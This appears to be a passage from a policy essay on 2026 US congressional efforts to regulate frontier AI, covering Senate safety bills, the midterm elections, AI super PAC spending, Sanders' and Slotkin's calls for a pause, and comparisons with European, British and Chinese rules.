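Josh Hawley calls his bill "pretty modest", according to Raw Story's *Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous* (2026). Its main purpose is to inform the government about what AI can do. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* quotes his co-sponsor, Richard Blumenthal, as wanting a federal body to examine models for threats to infrastructure, labour markets and civil liberties. The bill's programme could also produce the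 official evidence that a triggered commitment would need.

The negotiated draft had the best chance of becoming law, because John Thune leads the Senate majority and Ted Cruz chairs the relevant committee. Its terms appear in Stan (2026), *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, and Reuters obtained them from Senate aides and others. Developers of the most advanced models would have a "duty of care", a legal obligation to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The bill would also override state AI laws.

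The senators had nearly agreed on a bill in July. Disagreements with Anthropic then put the bill on hold, according to a Punchbowl News report relayed by Newsquawk. Anthropic supported regulation in general and wanted companies to have to disclose risks publicly, but it objected to giving the Commerce Department a continuing power to seek injunctions.

Coxon's resignation gave the talks new urgency. Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, reports that it "jolted awake" some lawmakers. IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (2026) cites sources who said the resignation had largely motivated the bill. Since the senators already had a draft in July, the resignation probably sped up the bill rather than prompting it.

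Within a day, Gold (2026) reported in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* that the senators disagreed about how far the bill should go and who should run the safety tests. By 29 September the talks had stalled, according to Everett and Gold (2026) in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*.

In the House, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan proposed a draft that would override state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Whether to override state laws is hard to settle in every such negotiation because companies want one national rule, while people who distrust Congress fear it will replace working state laws with a weaker federal one.

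### From a majority to a law

Many bills fail because Congress has little time. On 21 July, the House and Senate had only 33 shared working days left in the year (Duball, 2026, *Congressional stalemates take wind out of US digital policy sails*). When the Associated Press asked members of Congress about AI in September, the Republican senator Rick Scott listed other unfinished business, including a budget, and asked, "So you think we're going to get AI done?" The Democratic senator Mark Warner said, "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment." Both quotes appear in Stanciuc (2026), *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*.

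Congress makes time for issues that members think will decide elections, and in the first half of 2026 AI wasn't one of them. In Navigator Research's *Congressional Battleground Issues Survey* (2026), 1 percent of likely voters in closely contested districts said in May that AI should be Congress's top priority. Echelon Insights' *June 2026 Voter Omnibus* (2026) found that 4 percent of voters considered AI the biggest or second-biggest issue facing the country, compared with 46 percent for the cost of living. Only 6 percent of the senior congressional staffers surveyed for Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) expected AI or data centres to be among voters' three most important issues.

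A popular position can win a candidate very few votes when the issue has low salience. If two-thirds of voters in a district want AI slowed and one-third don't, but AI decides the vote of only a small, equal share of each group, supporting a slowdown gains a candidate few votes on balance.

| Share of voters whose vote AI decides | Candidate's net gain from backing a slowdown |
|---|---|
| 1 percent | 0.3 points |
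| 4 percent | 1.3 points |
| 12 percent | 4 points |

If backing a slowdown prompts an advertising campaign that takes 2 points from the candidate, the position helps the candidate overall only in the last row of the table. However, the polls may understate how much AI matters to voters, since a voter who names the cost of living as a main concern may be thinking of an electricity bill that rose after a data centre opened nearby.

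Even a bill that many members support needs someone to schedule a vote. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders in September to hold a vote on their bill. Cruz had cancelled a committee session on AI before the August recess, saying he wanted to focus on child safety. But control of the agenda doesn't explain why the negotiated draft stalled, because Thune, who largely decides what the Senate votes on, helped write it.

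The president's opposition is a bigger obstacle. Most bills need 60 of the 100 senators to end debate, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes, so Republicans would have to join Democrats against their own president. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) links the lack of consensus to Trump's opposition to regulation. Trump's term ends in January 2029, which would be too late to wait for a different president if the AI Futures Project's forecasts for 2027 are right.

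Party competition makes such cooperation harder. When Democrats made Trump's refusal to slow AI a campaign issue, they gave their own voters a reason to care about it but made it politically riskier for Republicans to agree with them. The parties also tend to regulate different things. Reason's *Democrats and Republicans Both Want To Regulate AI* says that Republican bills tend to focus on how companies develop and deploy the technology, and Democratic ones on how individuals misuse it. Sanders's bill is an exception.

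Critics of AI companies have been better at blocking laws than at passing them. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a provision against state AI regulation from a budget bill, as the Cato Institute's *States Remain AI Regulatory Leader* recounts. The House version would have banned such regulation for ten years. Republican senator Marsha Blackburn, who led the effort to remove the provision, argued that states must be able to protect their children until Congress does. California and New York later passed safety laws for frontier AI that require companies to disclose information and report incidents but don't limit how fast they develop AI.

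### The November midterms

The elections on 3 November 2026 were the first national test of whether politicians could lose their seats over AI. Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) credits anger over data centres with shaping several important races.

Data centres were a major factor for over half of voters, but not the most important issue, according to exit polls reported in CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). Most voters who opposed a data centre in their community voted for Democrats, but most Republicans also opposed one and still voted Republican. CBS News (2026) concluded from the same polls that economic issues had hurt Trump's party.

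The exit polls may be consistent with the very low salience figures from the spring, because voters who would name food prices as their single most important issue could still say that data centres mattered to them. Salience probably also rose after the summer's hacking incidents and a campaign full of advertisements about AI, but the poll questions are too different to measure the increase.

Local ballot measures tested opinion more directly, because they asked voters about data centres without making them choose a candidate or party. Voters passed 46 of 47 measures restricting data centres, as Giella (2026) reports in *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*. That result is overwhelming, even considering that campaigners tend to put such measures on the ballot where they expect to win.

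Voters who oppose data centres don't necessarily want a pause in AI development. Krueger (2026), an AI researcher who founded the campaign group Evitable, argues in *The midterms weren't really about data centers* that they do. The AI Policy Institute's finding that AI safeguards soften opposition to data centres gives this view some support, but many people would oppose a large, noisy, power-hungry building whatever it contained.

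#### What the industry's money bought

Super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums, made AI a campaign issue long before November. The largest network, Leading the Future, opposes strict regulation and gets much of its money from an OpenAI executive and OpenAI investors. Its main opponent, Public First (not the research firm of the same name), favours regulation. In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge (2026) analysed both networks' campaign finance records for The Intercept. According to a summary, Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), the two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, including $21.3 million on one candidate, Alex Bores.

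Bores, who had written an AI regulation bill in the New York legislature, ran for Congress and lost the Democratic primary in June. He later said that the spending on the race "really served to elevate the issue of AI". Other politicians could conclude either that the industry will spend heavily to defeat its critics or that such spending makes critics famous. One race can't show how much the money mattered, especially since both sides were spending.

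The industry then held back its money. By late October, only 5 percent of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, and Leading the Future still had $34 million in cash. This suggests the industry doubted its spending would help where voters were paying attention.

Most of the Republicans whom AI super PACs backed lost, including their biggest general-election bet, in South Carolina, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". But Public First had an interest in describing them that way, and many of those Republicans would have lost anyway in a good year for Democrats.

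White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, found that the side backed by the AI and cryptocurrency industries had lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by the morning after the election. Together, the two industries had spent $74.7 million on the losing side and $28.3 million on the winning side.

*How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows that crypto accounted for about $170 million of the two industries' combined $250 million, and that its main super PAC spent $58.6 million on just three losing candidates. The midterm results don't prove that voters punished candidates for taking AI money, but they suggest that such money is less frightening than it looked in June. That may matter more for Congress than the results themselves, because fear of a well-funded opponent influences even members who never face one.

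### Sanders and Slotkin call for a pause

On 2 December Bernie Sanders told the Senate that AI was a "national emergency" and called for a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence. The declaration has no legal force, because only a president can declare one. Gioino (2026), in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*, calls the speech a preview of Democrats' plans for 2027, when Sanders will try again with a Democratic majority in the Senate. Faisal (2026), in *Bernie Sanders Declares AI a National Emergency*, reports that Sanders plans to reintroduce his bill, which will have to start again in the new Congress.

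Four days later Elissa Slotkin, a Democratic senator from Michigan, went further in some respects. In an interview, she called for an immediate pause on the most advanced models, new data centres and sales of powerful chips to China (Popli, 2026, *Slotkin Calls for Pause on Advanced AI Development, Chip Sales to China*). Her plan also includes an AI Bill of Rights (McNamara, 2026, *US Sen. Elissa Slotkin calls for moratorium on advanced AI projects*).

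Slotkin presents this as a national security issue. The ban on chip sales would slow Chinese developers too, which partly answers the objection that a pause would give China the lead. However, Chinese developers could still use the chips they have, make their own and learn from published American research.

She also wants a joint committee of the House and Senate, modelled on the one Congress created in 1946 to oversee atomic energy. A committee with its own expert staff could see evidence that companies won't publish, such as what Anthropic removed from METR's assessment. But the precedent is mixed for people who want to slow AI, because close oversight by Congress did not prevent an arms race. The American nuclear stockpile grew from a handful of bombs to more than 31,000 during the atomic energy committee's first two decades.

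Other members are seeking milder measures. George Whitesides and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and the Republican Nathaniel Moran are starting a House caucus on AI safety and innovation. Whitesides says that doing nothing or banning AI is "a false choice". The polls suggest that most voters would agree with him.

From January, Democrats will control committees, hearings and the schedule in both chambers. They could demand documents from AI companies, hold votes that put Republicans on record and attach AI provisions to bills the president needs, such as the annual defence act. They would still need many Republican votes to pass a pause over Trump's veto. Thomas Massie, a departing Republican representative, doubts that either party would try hard. He told his followers that Congress will never "bite the hand that feeds it", because AI companies fund politicians and help write the rules.

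### Timelines, children, jobs and electricity

The politicians who want to restrict AI have different reasons, and many would be satisfied by laws that left frontier development alone.

Coxon's warning is the clearest case of politicians responding to an AI timeline. He wrote that people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", and senators hurried to finish a bill. An insider's resignation may have influenced them more than the date, though.

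Sanders relies less on a predicted date for superintelligence. *Sen. Bernie Sanders will declare AI a national emergency* (Curi, 2026) describes his strategy as centred on human survival, but his speech also covered jobs, privacy, democracy and children's emotional well-being. He said AI was advancing "at a pace once thought unimaginable". He accepted that experts' fears might prove misplaced, but said he would "rather be safe than sorry". That argument would work almost as well if superintelligence were 15 years away.

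Several Republicans have made protecting children their priority. When Hawley welcomed the failure of another attempt to block state AI laws, he told Fox News that Congress could start with a national ban on chatbots for minors. Such a ban might protect children, but it would hardly affect how fast companies train new models.

Other politicians see the problem as local. Summer Lee, a Democratic representative, wants a pause on new data centres because communities need safeguards (Deto, 2026, *Summer Lee wants a pause on new data centers*). In late September, the only AI measure Congress could plausibly have passed before the election was a weak one on electricity costs (News From The States, 2026, *'Dumbfounds us all'*).

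Restrictions on data centres could slow frontier AI even if their supporters only want cheaper electricity, because companies need data centres to train models. A few dozen local measures would probably just push construction elsewhere, but a national moratorium like Slotkin's would be harder to avoid. Support based on electricity prices is also easy to lose. If companies paid for their own power plants, politicians who cared only about household bills would no longer object, though the change wouldn't reassure those who feared superintelligence.

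### Europe, Britain and China

The European Union already has some of the powers that the Senate draft would create. Under its AI Act, companies that train the largest general-purpose models must assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission can fine companies that don't comply and restrict or withdraw their models. But the Commission also plans to build "gigafactories", computing centres big enough to train frontier models, because European leaders worry at least as much about falling behind as about AI moving too fast.

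Britain has put more effort into studying AI than into restricting it. Its AI Security Institute tests leading models, mostly by agreement with the companies. The Labour Party promised binding rules for the most powerful models before it won the 2024 election, but by the end of 2025 the government hadn't introduced a bill.

China regulates AI more tightly than the United States in some ways. Companies must register public chatbots, pass a security assessment that covers political content as well as safety, and label AI-generated material. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, expects China to keep to its own approach and thinks global cooperation is unlikely before a major incident. None of the European, British or Chinese measures limits how fast companies can improve their models, so the United States would have no existing foreign limit to match if it slowed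 down.
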